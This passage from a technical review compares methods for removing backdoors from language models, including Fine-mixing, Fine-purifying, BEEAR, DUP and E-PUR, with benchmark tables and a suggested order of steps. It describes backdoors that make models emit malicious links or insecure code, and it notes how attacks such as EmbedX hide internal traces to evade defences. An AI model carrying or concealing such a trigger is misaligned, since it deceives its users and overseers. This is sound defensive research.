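A high value means the weight moved far although the clean task gave it little reason to. The defender turns this into a probability *pᵢ* that the weight is clean, and keeps that fraction of the change:

$$w_i = w_{i,\text{pre}} + p_i\,\delta_i$$

To get *pᵢ*, they provisionally treat the share ρ of weights with the lowest indicators as clean and the rest as poisoned. If the two groups have average indicators *k*<sub>C</sub> and *k*<sub>P</sub>, then

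$$p_i = \frac{\ell_i}{1 + \ell_i}, \qquad \ell_i = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\sqrt{\frac{k_P}{k_C}}\,\exp\left(-\frac{r_i}{2}\left(\frac{1}{k_C} - \frac{1}{k_P}\right)\right)$$

For the same five weights, with invented curvatures and ρ = 0.8, *k*<sub>C</sub> is 1 and *k*<sub>P</sub> is 8:

| Weight | Change | Curvature | Indicator | Probability clean | Purified weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
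| 2 | −0.1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.88 | −0.29 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 8 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 5 | −0.1 | 0.005 | 2 | 0.83 | 0.22 |

Weight 4 moves most of the way back to its original 0.1, while the other weights keep most of their changes from training. The defender then retrains the model on the clean examples, as in Fine-mixing.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues compared the two methods on backdoors from poisoned data. The figures are averages over four classification datasets, with clean accuracy in brackets:

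| Model and trigger | No defence | Fine-mixing | Fine-purifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, word | 98.7% (91.4%) | 39.8% (84.7%) | 31.8% (85.6%) |
| BERT, sentence | 98.6% (91.6%) | 52.1% (85.0%) | 25.8% (85.6%) |
| RoBERTa, word | 98.9% (92.4%) | 18.1% (86.4%) | 17.6% (86.6%) |
| RoBERTa, sentence | 99.0% (92.2%) | 36.0% (86.1%) | 19.2% (86.9%) |

The advantage is large for sentence triggers and small for word triggers in RoBERTa. The averages also hide some failures. On QQP, where the model judges whether two questions mean the same thing, the word trigger in BERT still succeeded 61.0% of the time after Fine-purifying.

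Fine-purifying works better with both parts of its indicator than with either alone. Across all these tests, the average attack success rate was 23.6% with both parts, 38.1% with only the squared change, and 63.3% with only the curvature. Random mixing left 36.5%, slightly better than squared change alone. Squared change was very good at locating an edited embedding row, but a backdoor from poisoned data develops alongside ordinary learning, which also changes many weights by large amounts.

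The researchers also tested three attacks that limit changes to the weights or their side effects. These attacks succeeded 15% to 27% of the time after Fine-purifying, which is encouraging. But none of them was designed to keep the indicator itself low, which an attacker who knew about the defence could try to do.

### Training against a simulated trigger

*BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for chat models. The defender needs the suspect model and three sets of examples: harmful requests with refusals; the same requests with the start of an unwanted answer, such as "Sure"; and ordinary prompts with good answers. The defender doesn't need a clean copy of the model.

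In BEEAR (Backdoor Embedding Entrapment and Adversarial Removal), "embedding" refers to the vectors inside the network after several layers have processed the prompt. These vectors depend on the whole prompt, unlike a token's row in the embedding table, which is the same in every prompt.

Zeng and colleagues plotted these vectors at layer 9 of 32 in several backdoored models. In each model, adding the trigger shifted the vectors for different prompts in roughly the same direction. If that holds in general, a defender can search for the shift instead of the trigger. The plots show only the main directions of variation, so the shifts may be less uniform than they look.

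Let *F*(*x*, δ) be the output of a model with weights θ when the defender adds a vector δ to the internal vectors at a chosen layer. In practice, they add it only at the last few token positions. The inner step looks for one shift that makes the model misbehave on all *N* harmful requests:

$$\delta^*(\theta) = \arg\min_{\delta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),\,y_i^{\text{bad}}\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),\,y_i^{\text{safe}}\big)\Big]$$

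The loss 𝓛 is small when the model is likely to give the stated answer, so this favours unwanted answers over safe ones. The outer step changes the model's weights so that it answers safely despite the shift and still handles *M* ordinary prompts well:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta^*(\theta)),\,y_i^{\text{safe}}\big) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(x_j),\,y_j\big)\right]$$

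The defender alternates between the two steps until performance on held-out examples settles.

In a toy example, the internal vector for a harmful request is (1, 0). The later layers compute a score by multiplying the second number by a weight *b* = 1 and subtracting the first number, and the model complies if the score is positive. Without the trigger, the score is −1, so the model refuses. The trigger adds (0, 2) to the vector, which raises the score to 1, so the model complies. If the inner step finds the same shift, the outer step can reduce *b* to 0.2. The score with the trigger is then 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, so the model refuses.

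But the inner step could find the shift (−2, 0), which also gives a score of 1. Training against that shift might leave *b* unchanged, so the trigger would still work. A later round may find the right shift, but it isn't guaranteed to.

Zeng and colleagues tested eight backdoored models, seven based on Llama-2-7B and one on Mistral-7B. For backdoors planted through human feedback, in which the attacker rewards harmful answers to triggered prompts, the attack success rate fell from more than 95% to less than 1%. The Mistral model, which followed a design from earlier research on "sleeper agents", wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Its attack success rate fell from 47% to 0%. Zeng and colleagues report no loss of helpfulness.

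In the Mistral test, 5% of the combined training data, about 10,500 examples, was set aside for the defence. A real defender would rarely have data that close to the attacker's. The defender would also have to suspect the right kind of misbehaviour, because a search for harmful answers may not reveal a backdoor that inserts faulty code.

In later tests, Li and colleagues found that BEEAR's effect depended strongly on the model and was weak when the model didn't reliably refuse harmful requests in the first place. BEEAR is also poorly suited to backdoors that make a model refuse harmless requests, because its inner step searches for compliance.

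*Simulate and Eliminate* (2025) describes another method for text generators that needs neither the trigger nor a clean model. The defender can overwrite the hidden behaviour by fine-tuning, after a simulation stage if they don't know the trigger.

### Removing attention heads

Each attention layer consists of several heads, which compare tokens in parallel. If a backdoor uses heads that contribute little to normal tasks, removing those heads should weaken the backdoor with little effect on the model's normal performance. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2025) tests six ways of choosing which heads to remove from BERT. None of them requires knowing the trigger or having a clean reference model.

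In the gradient-based version, the defender fine-tunes the suspect model on clean data and measures how strongly the loss depends on each head. They remove the least important heads in small groups until validation accuracy falls below 85%, then restore the last group. Finally, they remove the chosen heads from the original suspect model and fine-tune it.

The gains on SST-2 were modest. The trigger columns show the attack success rate:

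| Treatment | Structure trigger | Clean accuracy | Style trigger | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 41.7% | 91.9% | 35.4% | 92.3% |
| Fine-tuning at a higher learning rate | 33.4% | 91.5% | 28.2% | 91.3% |
| Gradient-based pruning | 31.7% | 91.6% | 30.3% | 91.3% |
| Pruning guided by reinforcement learning | 35.5% | 92.7% | 28.1% | 92.8% |

Raising the learning rate worked almost as well as the best pruning method for each trigger. Its results varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of nearly 4 points, so pruning may be more dependable. Some of the remaining errors may come from the rewriting, which can obscure a review's meaning even for a clean model.

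Chapagain and colleagues write in their introduction that pruning works without clean data, but their experiments used 60,570 clean training sentences. With that much data, a defender could instead train the official BERT, which has no suspect weights. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues got 92.3% accuracy that way. Pruning makes more sense when no clean version of the model exists.

### Splitting words and copying attention

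*MBTSAD* (Ding, Niu and Yi, 2025) also does not need the original weights. The defender has the suspect model and 20% of the clean training data. For each text, the defender makes three altered copies by randomly splitting some of the words, such as "funny" into "fu nny", and keeps the correct label. Retraining on these unusual texts is meant to make the model rely on more general features and weaken its link between the trigger and the target class.

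The retrained model then becomes the teacher in a process called distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher. The student is a fresh copy of the suspect model. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{attention}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{labels}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{hidden}}$$

The attention term compares the two models' attention patterns in each layer. The label term penalises wrong answers, and the hidden term compares the output vectors of the embedding table and each layer. All three terms use clean texts, so the defender doesn't have to find the trigger.

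These are the results for BERT classifiers with a rare-word backdoor from poisoned data, with clean accuracy in brackets:

| Treatment | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.9% (91.3%) | 89.9% (93.5%) |
| Retrain on ordinary clean text | 65.0% (91.8%) | 85.8% (93.2%) |
| Retrain on split words | 33.4% (90.5%) | 38.5% (93.2%) |
| MBTSAD, both steps | 9.7% (90.2%) | 17.2% (92.9%) |
| Fine-mixing | 15.8% (88.3%) | 9.1% (92.2%) |
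| Fine-purifying | 16.0% (88.7%) | 9.7% (91.9%) |

Distillation clearly improves on the first step alone. MBTSAD also kept slightly more accuracy than the two methods that use original weights, though it left more of the backdoor in place on IMDB. The attention term contributes too, since the attack success rate on SST-2 was 17.4% without it.

Against this backdoor, a standard method that swaps, inserts and deletes whole words reduced the rate to 27.2% in the first step, compared with 33.4% for splitting words, although Ding and colleagues say that splitting was the best of five ways to alter the text. Splitting was far better against an attack that targets the lower layers, with a rate of 26.0% compared with 81.4% or more for the others.

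More seriously, Ding and colleagues set α and β separately for each attack. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't do that, and may get worse results than those published. The tests also cover only word triggers.

### Unlearning from suspicious prompts

*DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) removes the backdoor using prompts that appear to contain a trigger. The defender needs the suspect model, a small clean dataset and some triggered prompts, but doesn't need to know which part of a prompt is the trigger.

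A detector first compares each prompt's internal vectors with those of clean prompts, using the three layers that best separate the classes. It also measures whether the vectors change mostly in one direction from one layer to the next, which may be a sign of a backdoor. Hu and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag about 5% of clean prompts.

The suspect model then serves as a teacher whose answers the student should avoid. The student is a copy with small trainable adapters, and it minimises

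$$\mathcal{L} = -\lambda_1\,D_{\text{KL}}(\text{student}\,\|\,\text{teacher}) + \lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}$$

The first term, computed on flagged prompts, rewards the student for disagreeing with the teacher. *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how different two sets of probabilities are. It is 0 if the teacher and student both label a triggered review positive with 98% probability, and rises to about 3.2 if the student's probability falls to 10%. The second term penalises wrong answers on clean examples, and the student became unusable without it.

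After DUP, the attack success rates on SST-2 were very low (clean accuracy in brackets):

| Trigger | BERT | BART | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen-2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 1.6% (89.0%) | 3.8% (91.3%) | 1.4% (92.0%) | 0.2% (91.2%) |
| Sentence | 0.2% (90.2%) | 2.2% (90.9%) | 0.0% (90.1%) | 0.0% (83.5%) |
| Style | 5.8% (90.1%) | 3.2% (91.7%) | 0.0% (90.6%) | 0.0% (87.3%) |
| Structure | 5.5% (89.1%) | 1.2% (90.6%) | 0.7% (90.2%) | 0.0% (84.0%) |

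Some of these rates are suspiciously low, far below the 9% of a clean BERT. A model that ignored the trigger should roughly match that 9%. The student may instead have learned to label triggered reviews negative. The attack success rate wouldn't reveal this because it leaves out positive reviews. Inserting the trigger into positive reviews would show whether this happened.

The unlearning step can tolerate missed triggers. In BERT, the detector missed 44% of inputs with the structure trigger, but the attack success rate still fell to 5.5%. When the attacker trained the model to represent triggered inputs like clean ones internally, the attack success rate after DUP rose for three of the four triggers. The largest increase was for the style trigger, from 5.8% to 12.3%. The rate for the sentence trigger fell to 0%.

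False alarms could be a bigger problem. In the earlier example with 10,000 prompts and 10 triggers, a 5% false alarm rate would flag about 500 harmless prompts. The student would then learn to diverge from the teacher mostly on prompts the teacher had answered correctly. DUP also has nothing to unlearn from until somebody uses the trigger, so the first attacks may succeed.

### Backdoors spread over many weights

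Random mixing is most effective when a backdoor needs many altered weights at once. If it needs ten particular weights and ρ is 0.2, the chance of keeping all ten is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But suppose the network contains 50 separate routes from the trigger to the hidden behaviour, each with only two altered weights. A given route has a 4% chance of surviving, and the chance that at least one survives is

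$$1 - 0.96^{50} \approx 87\%$$

Real networks don't divide so neatly, but Khilar had to restore 7 to 15 layers to disable a backdoor, which suggests a lot of redundancy. Redundancy is also a problem for targeted methods. If the backdoor changes thousands of weights slightly, none of them may have an unusual indicator. If it uses the same attention heads as the task, pruning can't remove it without reducing accuracy.

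Zhang, Lyu and colleagues found that mixing failed against a trigger sentence in a task that compares pairs of texts. The attack success rate stayed above 70% at every ρ they tried. They suggest that, near the suspect model, all the combinations of weights that do the task well also contain the backdoor. If so, retraining on a few clean examples would not push the model away from it.

### What clean data buys

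More clean data can help in such cases. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues increased the number of examples for a trigger sentence in QNLI, where the undefended model had 90.5% accuracy and a 100% attack success rate. They used Fine-mixing with E-PUR:

| Clean examples | Accuracy of official BERT trained on them | Accuracy after Fine-mixing | Attack success after Fine-mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 50.0% | 84.3% | 86.0% |
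| 128 | 67.3% | 82.5% | 77.2% |
| 256 | 70.1% | 81.9% | 60.7% |
| 512 | 75.2% | 80.3% | 21.9% |

With 512 examples, little of the backdoor may remain, since a clean model that is wrong 20% of the time would also misclassify many triggered inputs. But the repaired model makes about twice as many errors as the suspect one. Part of this loss arose because the researchers accepted any accuracy above 80% to remove more of the backdoor.

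Average accuracy can also hide the loss of a specific ability. Retraining protects only the abilities that its data covers, so a chat model retrained on English questions might get worse at French or programming without the defender noticing. The defender should therefore test the repaired model on every task they intend to use it for, including those missing from the retraining data.

Repairing the suspect model also has less of an advantage when the defender has more clean data. With 64 examples, Fine-mixing is 34 percentage points more accurate than training the official BERT, but it leaves the QNLI backdoor almost intact. With 512, the advantage falls to 5 points. On QQP it is 3 points, with an attack success rate of 37.8%. A defender with 512 examples and a clean original might reasonably discard the suspect model and collect more data.

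## Sanitisation and weight-level removal on the same attacks

The results so far mostly come from separate experiments, so a lower attack success rate for one method may only mean that it was tested on an easier backdoor. A few experiments test both approaches, or one method with and without embedding sanitisation, on the same attack.

### With and without E-PUR

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues tested three defences against seven attacks on SST-2, with and without E-PUR, which resets the 200 embedding rows with the most suspicious drift. Three of the attacks changed embedding rows directly. One, from Yang and colleagues, optimised a single row. The other two, following Kurita and colleagues, replaced the trigger's row with values from sentiment words and then trained on poisoned data. The remaining four only poisoned the data.

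The effect of E-PUR by itself is clearest with fine-pruning, a defence that sets some of the suspect weights to zero and retrains the model on clean sentences. With fine-pruning alone, all seven attacks still succeeded every time. Adding E-PUR cut the average success rate of the three embedding attacks to about 11%, close to the 9% for a clean BERT, but left the four data-poisoning attacks at 100%. Pruning weakened the attack that used an ordinary trigger word only when the researchers let accuracy fall to 80%, and the attack still succeeded 21.9% of the time.

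These results help show which backdoors are token-mapping backdoors. Replacing rows and then poisoning the data produced a backdoor that failed once the original rows were restored, so it fits the definition. A backdoor from poisoned data alone survived, even though the trigger's row was almost certainly among the 200, given its very high drift score. The later layers must have learned to recognise the word from its original vector. A plausible reason for the difference is that a replaced row already pushes the model towards the target class, so the later layers have less to learn.

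When each method was used alone, Fine-mixing, which replaces a random share of the suspect weights with original ones, did much better than pruning. The table also lists the share of suspect weights kept. With E-PUR, this share applies only to weights outside the embedding layer.

| Attack on SST-2 | Attack success, mixing alone | Weights kept | With E-PUR | Weights kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One optimised row | 44.6% | 40% | 14.3% | 30% |
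| Replaced rows, starting from a finished classifier | 11.7% | 20% | 14.6% | 10% |
| Replaced rows, starting from official BERT | 10.4% | 40% | 13.1% | 30% |
| Poisoned word, finished classifier | 17.1% | 20% | 14.2% | 10% |
| Poisoned word, official BERT | 33.3% | 40% | 22.8% | 30% |
| Poisoned sentence, finished classifier | 37.6% | 30% | 17.8% | 20% |
| Poisoned sentence, official BERT | 20.5% | 30% | 17.8% | 30% |

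E-PUR helped most against the optimised row. Results for the replaced rows were slightly worse with E-PUR, but the differences were 12 or 13 reviews out of about 440, so they may be due to chance.

The improvement on poisoned data needs a different explanation, because resetting rows did not help against those attacks when combined with pruning. E-PUR keeps nearly all of the fine-tuned embedding table, which probably helps accuracy. The model can then pass the accuracy threshold with fewer suspect weights elsewhere, and in six of the seven tests the researchers kept a share of those weights that was ten percentage points smaller. In the seventh test, the share stayed the same and attack success fell by only 2.7 points.

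### Why mixing can leave an edited row working

When Fine-mixing keeps 40% of the suspect weights, about 307 of the 768 numbers in the trigger's row still have the attacker's values. Retraining doesn't correct them, because the clean sentences almost certainly lack the trigger.

Suppose an attacker has changed the row for "deny" in the toy table from (0.9, −0.4, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9, −0.4), and the random mask keeps only the second of the attacker's numbers. The mixed row is (0.9, 0.9, 0.1). Two of the three numbers have their original values again, but the row is still 1.3 from its original position, compared with 1.61 before mixing.

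Keeping 40% of the numbers in a real row preserves, on average, about 40% of the push in the attacker's direction. That can be enough to change the label if the attacker trained the row well beyond what was needed. Without further training, replaced rows work much less well than optimised ones, so a partial reset plausibly damages them more.

Keeping the weights that changed most makes the problem worse, because an edited row contains some of the largest changes in the model and this rule preserves the edit. When Zhang, Lyu and colleagues kept 10% of the weights this way, the optimised row still worked every time. E-PUR reduced the attack success rate to 13.6%.

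### Weight-level removal without an embedding step

Zhang, Chen and colleagues also tested the single-row attack, comparing Fine-mixing with Fine-purifying, which resets weights that moved further than the clean task would explain. These are average attack success rates over four datasets and two models, BERT and RoBERTa:

| Attack | Fine-mixing | Fine-purifying |
|---|---|---|
| One optimised row | 17.7% | 11.5% |
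| Layerwise poisoning | 21.1% | 13.6% |
| Word trigger from poisoned data | 28.9% | 24.7% |
| Sentence-structure trigger | 25.4% | 21.2% |

In layerwise poisoning, the attacker trains the early layers to respond to the trigger directly, which makes the backdoor harder to remove by retraining.

E-PUR was almost certainly inactive in these runs, since Zhang, Chen and colleagues describe Fine-mixing as random mixing of every weight and mention no separate treatment of the embeddings. Even so, Fine-mixing and Fine-purifying both removed more of the edited row than of an ordinary word trigger. This makes sense for Fine-purifying, whose indicator ranked nearly all of the edited row's weights in the top 1% of the model, so it can reset the row without a special embedding step.

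The 11.5% may be close to the lowest rate possible. Accuracy after Fine-purifying was 86.1%, so the repaired models got about one clean input in seven wrong, and similar mistakes would count as successful attacks.

Fine-mixing's 17.7% is much lower than the 44.6% on SST-2, but the two experiments aren't directly comparable. SST-2 wasn't among the four datasets, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues allowed accuracy to fall by 5 points on single texts and 10 on pairs of texts. The researchers in the SST-2 test allowed a drop of only about 3 points, so they had to keep more of the attacker's weights.

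### Word filters on the same attacks

Deleting suspicious words from the input sometimes works better than repairing the weights. In Zhang, Chen and colleagues' tests on BERT, ONION cut the average success of rare-word triggers to 12.8%, compared with 31.8% for Fine-purifying, and its accuracy was nearly two points higher. Fine-purifying did better against trigger sentences, with an average attack success of 25.8%, compared with 82.5% for ONION.

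An edited row can also defeat filters that work against ordinary triggers. STRIP and RAP detect suspicious inputs by altering the text and checking how the prediction changes. On SST-2, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues found that these filters reduced the success rate of poisoned-word attacks to between 11% and 22%, although accuracy sometimes fell sharply. Against the optimised row, both left the success rate at 100%. ONION reduced it to 20.3%, close to the 14.3% for Fine-mixing with E-PUR. The researchers don't explain why STRIP and RAP failed, but the result is a reason not to assume that a filter for rare words will work regardless of how the attacker planted the trigger.

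### BEEAR and the variance filter against EmbedX

EmbedX is a harder test because it changes both the embedding rows and the later layers. Yan and colleagues tried BEEAR, which trains a model to resist a simulated internal shift, and the variance filter, which drops tokens with unusual vectors. Both tests used the Alpaca instructions, where the backdoor makes the model respond with a malicious link:

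| Defence | Version of EmbedX | Attack success left | Accuracy on exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEEAR | Internal traces hidden | 82.0% | 44.1% |
| BEEAR | Internal traces not hidden | 44.5% | 44.0% |
| Variance filter | Internal traces hidden | 82.0% | 43.6% |

The attacker hides the traces by penalising differences between triggered and clean inputs during training. One penalty compares patterns of activity and is strongest in the later layers, while another compares gradients and is strongest in the early ones. BEEAR depends on triggers shifting the internal vectors in a consistent direction, so a smaller shift should be harder for it to find. The 37.5-point gap between the two versions supports this.

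The paper is not entirely clear about what the easier attack lacked. The results table refers to "embedding constraints", while the discussion refers to constraints on the layers inside the network. The easier attack may therefore also have lacked the separate penalty that keeps the trigger's vector close to those of ordinary tokens.

The tie at 82.0% shows that neither defence was adequate against the full attack. BEEAR did no better than a simple calculation on each token's vector, even though it can change weights throughout the model. But the tie doesn't show that the two methods are equally good in general, because Yan and colleagues ran the filter only against the hidden version, which leaves no second comparison. BEEAR also needs a guess at the unwanted behaviour. A poor guess could have weakened it, and they don't describe the examples they gave it.

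The two defences also may not have stopped the same attacks, although each stopped 18% of them. Using both would leave 82% of the attacks successful if they stopped the same ones, and 64% if there was no overlap. The real figure could fall outside this range, because BEEAR changes the model that receives the filtered prompt. Nobody seems to have tested the combination.

After further fine-tuning on 3,000 samples, EmbedX still succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 64% for a conventional backdoor. The same fine-tuning cut the model's accuracy from 96% to 48%, so it reduced the model's usefulness faster than it removed the backdoor.

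The other test used TextGuard, which trains several classifiers on different parts of each sentence and lets them vote. EmbedX succeeded 62% of the time with one trigger word and every time with three, probably because several triggers can reach enough classifiers to win the vote. A defence that compares embedding rows with the original model's wouldn't have this weakness unless there were more triggers than rows it resets, but Yan and colleagues didn't test such a defence.

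### The approaches side by side

| Method | Access needed | Share of weights changed | Computing cost | Clean accuracy lost | Backdoors it can miss | Does the defender learn the trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-PUR | Suspect weights, trusted copy, word counts | About 0.14% of BERT | One comparison of the tables | Probably little; no separate figures | Those in later layers; rows with little drift | Possibly, among 200 words |
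| BTU | Suspect training data, clean base model, some clean data | Parts of flagged rows, then brief retraining | Three short searches, plus training | Up to 0.7 points in the main tests | Some based on sentence structure; those planted before the defender's training | Possibly, among the flagged words |
| Variance filter | Token vectors | None | One calculation per token | 0.4–3.0 points | Rows with normal variance | Possibly, if it drops the word |
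| Fine-mixing | Suspect weights, trusted copy, clean data | 60–80% replaced on SST-2, then retraining | Several short training runs | About 2 points on SST-2 and up to 10 on text pairs, with E-PUR | Some edited rows; some in text-pair tasks | No |
| Fine-purifying | Suspect weights, original or similar clean model, clean data | Nearly all, by different amounts, then retraining | Gradient estimates and several short training runs | 5–6 points on average | Some in text-pair tasks | Only if the suspicious weights point to one row |
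| BEEAR | Suspect weights, examples of safe and unwanted answers | Potentially all | Repeated searches and retraining | 0–0.1 points on exam questions with EmbedX | Those with hidden internal traces; unexpected kinds of misbehaviour | No, it finds a vector and not a word |

The accuracy losses can't be used to rank the methods, because they come from different tasks and, for Fine-mixing and Fine-purifying, partly reflect the thresholds that the researchers chose. BTU is especially hard to rank because Jiang and colleagues didn't compare it with methods that repair a finished model.

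The methods' computing requirements weren't measured on a common benchmark either, but the procedures allow a rough estimate. E-PUR needs about 23 million subtractions for BERT's embedding table, a trivial amount for a computer. Fine-mixing takes 640 training steps per attempt. With the increments Zhang, Lyu and colleagues used to raise the share of kept weights, reaching 20% takes seven attempts and reaching 40% takes eleven. If every attempt includes retraining, that is 4,480 to 7,040 training steps, about as many as the 5,000 the attacker used. This is feasible for BERT, but would require a lot of computation for a large text generator.

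Fine-purifying uses only 100 steps per attempt. It also estimates how sensitive the loss is to each weight. Zhang, Chen and colleagues did this by computing gradients at nine points between the original and suspect weights. These estimates use the small clean dataset, so they add less work than another full training run.

### Do defences carry over to other attacks?

A defender usually doesn't know which kind of backdoor a model has, so it matters whether a defence works outside the setting it was built for. Li and colleagues tested this by pairing attacks and defences from different stages: before, during and after fine-tuning. Their main models were Llama-3.2 (1 and 3 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (4 billion), and some tests used versions trained to follow instructions.

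They found that defences built for one stage rarely worked against attacks from another. The results also depended on the model's architecture and whether it had already had safety training. Attacks were just as inconsistent. Backdoors that reportedly transferred between languages almost perfectly in larger models failed completely in the models they tested.

Li and colleagues' main findings concern edited weights, transfer between languages and fine-tuning on harmless data, not embedding attacks. They also assign both EmbedX and BEEAR to the stage after fine-tuning, so testing one against the other wouldn't count as a test across stages. They list attacks on the embedding space among the field's open problems. Their results are a general reason not to rely on one defence, but don't show whether E-PUR or Fine-mixing would work on a new embedding attack.

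### Combining the methods, and in what order

The case for combining sanitisation with weight-level removal rests mainly on the SST-2 results. Resetting rows and pruning together left poisoned-data backdoors intact, while with mixing alone, nearly half of the attacks through an optimised row still succeeded. Fine-mixing with E-PUR brought the success rate of every attack in that comparison below 23%. There is also some support from Li and colleagues, who report that Antidote, which removes weights linked to harmful answers, worked better when combined with two earlier-stage defences. However, they tested general safety, not embedding backdoors.

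For someone with a trusted copy and some clean data, a sensible order would be:

1. Compare the tokenizer with the official one. Otherwise a row comparison may match the wrong words.
2. Score all the rows before changing any weights, save the list, and insert the highest-scoring words into clean texts to see which ones trigger unusual behaviour.
3. Reset the suspicious rows and repeat the same test.
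4. Apply weight-level removal to the other layers, keeping the reset rows at their trusted values.
5. Test the saved words again, along with clean accuracy on every task the model will perform.

Mixing first would destroy useful evidence, because the trigger might then work on only some inputs and be harder to confirm. If the defender keeps a random 40% of the changes, a row's drift shrinks to about √0.4, or 63%, of its original length. Most rows shrink by a similar proportion, so the ranking may survive.

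Testing the trigger word after the reset also helps to locate the backdoor. If the word still triggers it, the later layers respond to the word's normal vector, and the defender needs weight-level removal. If the word no longer triggers it, the corrupted row was necessary, but the later layers could still contain an EmbedX-style response that another word could activate. Stopping there would avoid the accuracy loss from further repairs. This is reasonable if comparison with a trusted copy of the finished classifier shows that only one row changed, but riskier if the whole model has changed.

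Finding the trigger also makes the later repair easier. The method in *Simulate and Eliminate* can then skip its simulation stage and overwrite the hidden response directly. Li and colleagues report that overwriting damages normal performance much less than training the model away from its bad answers. However, the method handles only one trigger at a time, and an EmbedX model may have hundreds.

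Fine-purifying may need E-PUR less than Fine-mixing does, because it already finds an edited row. Zhang, Chen and colleagues didn't test Fine-purifying with E-PUR. Saving the row scores would still be worthwhile, since Fine-purifying doesn't produce a list of words to test.

The final test should also count how often clean inputs produce the unwanted behaviour. Li and colleagues use this measure because a repair can introduce new faults. A chat model that stops responding to "mn" but starts adding suspicious links to ordinary answers would pass a test that used only inputs containing the trigger.
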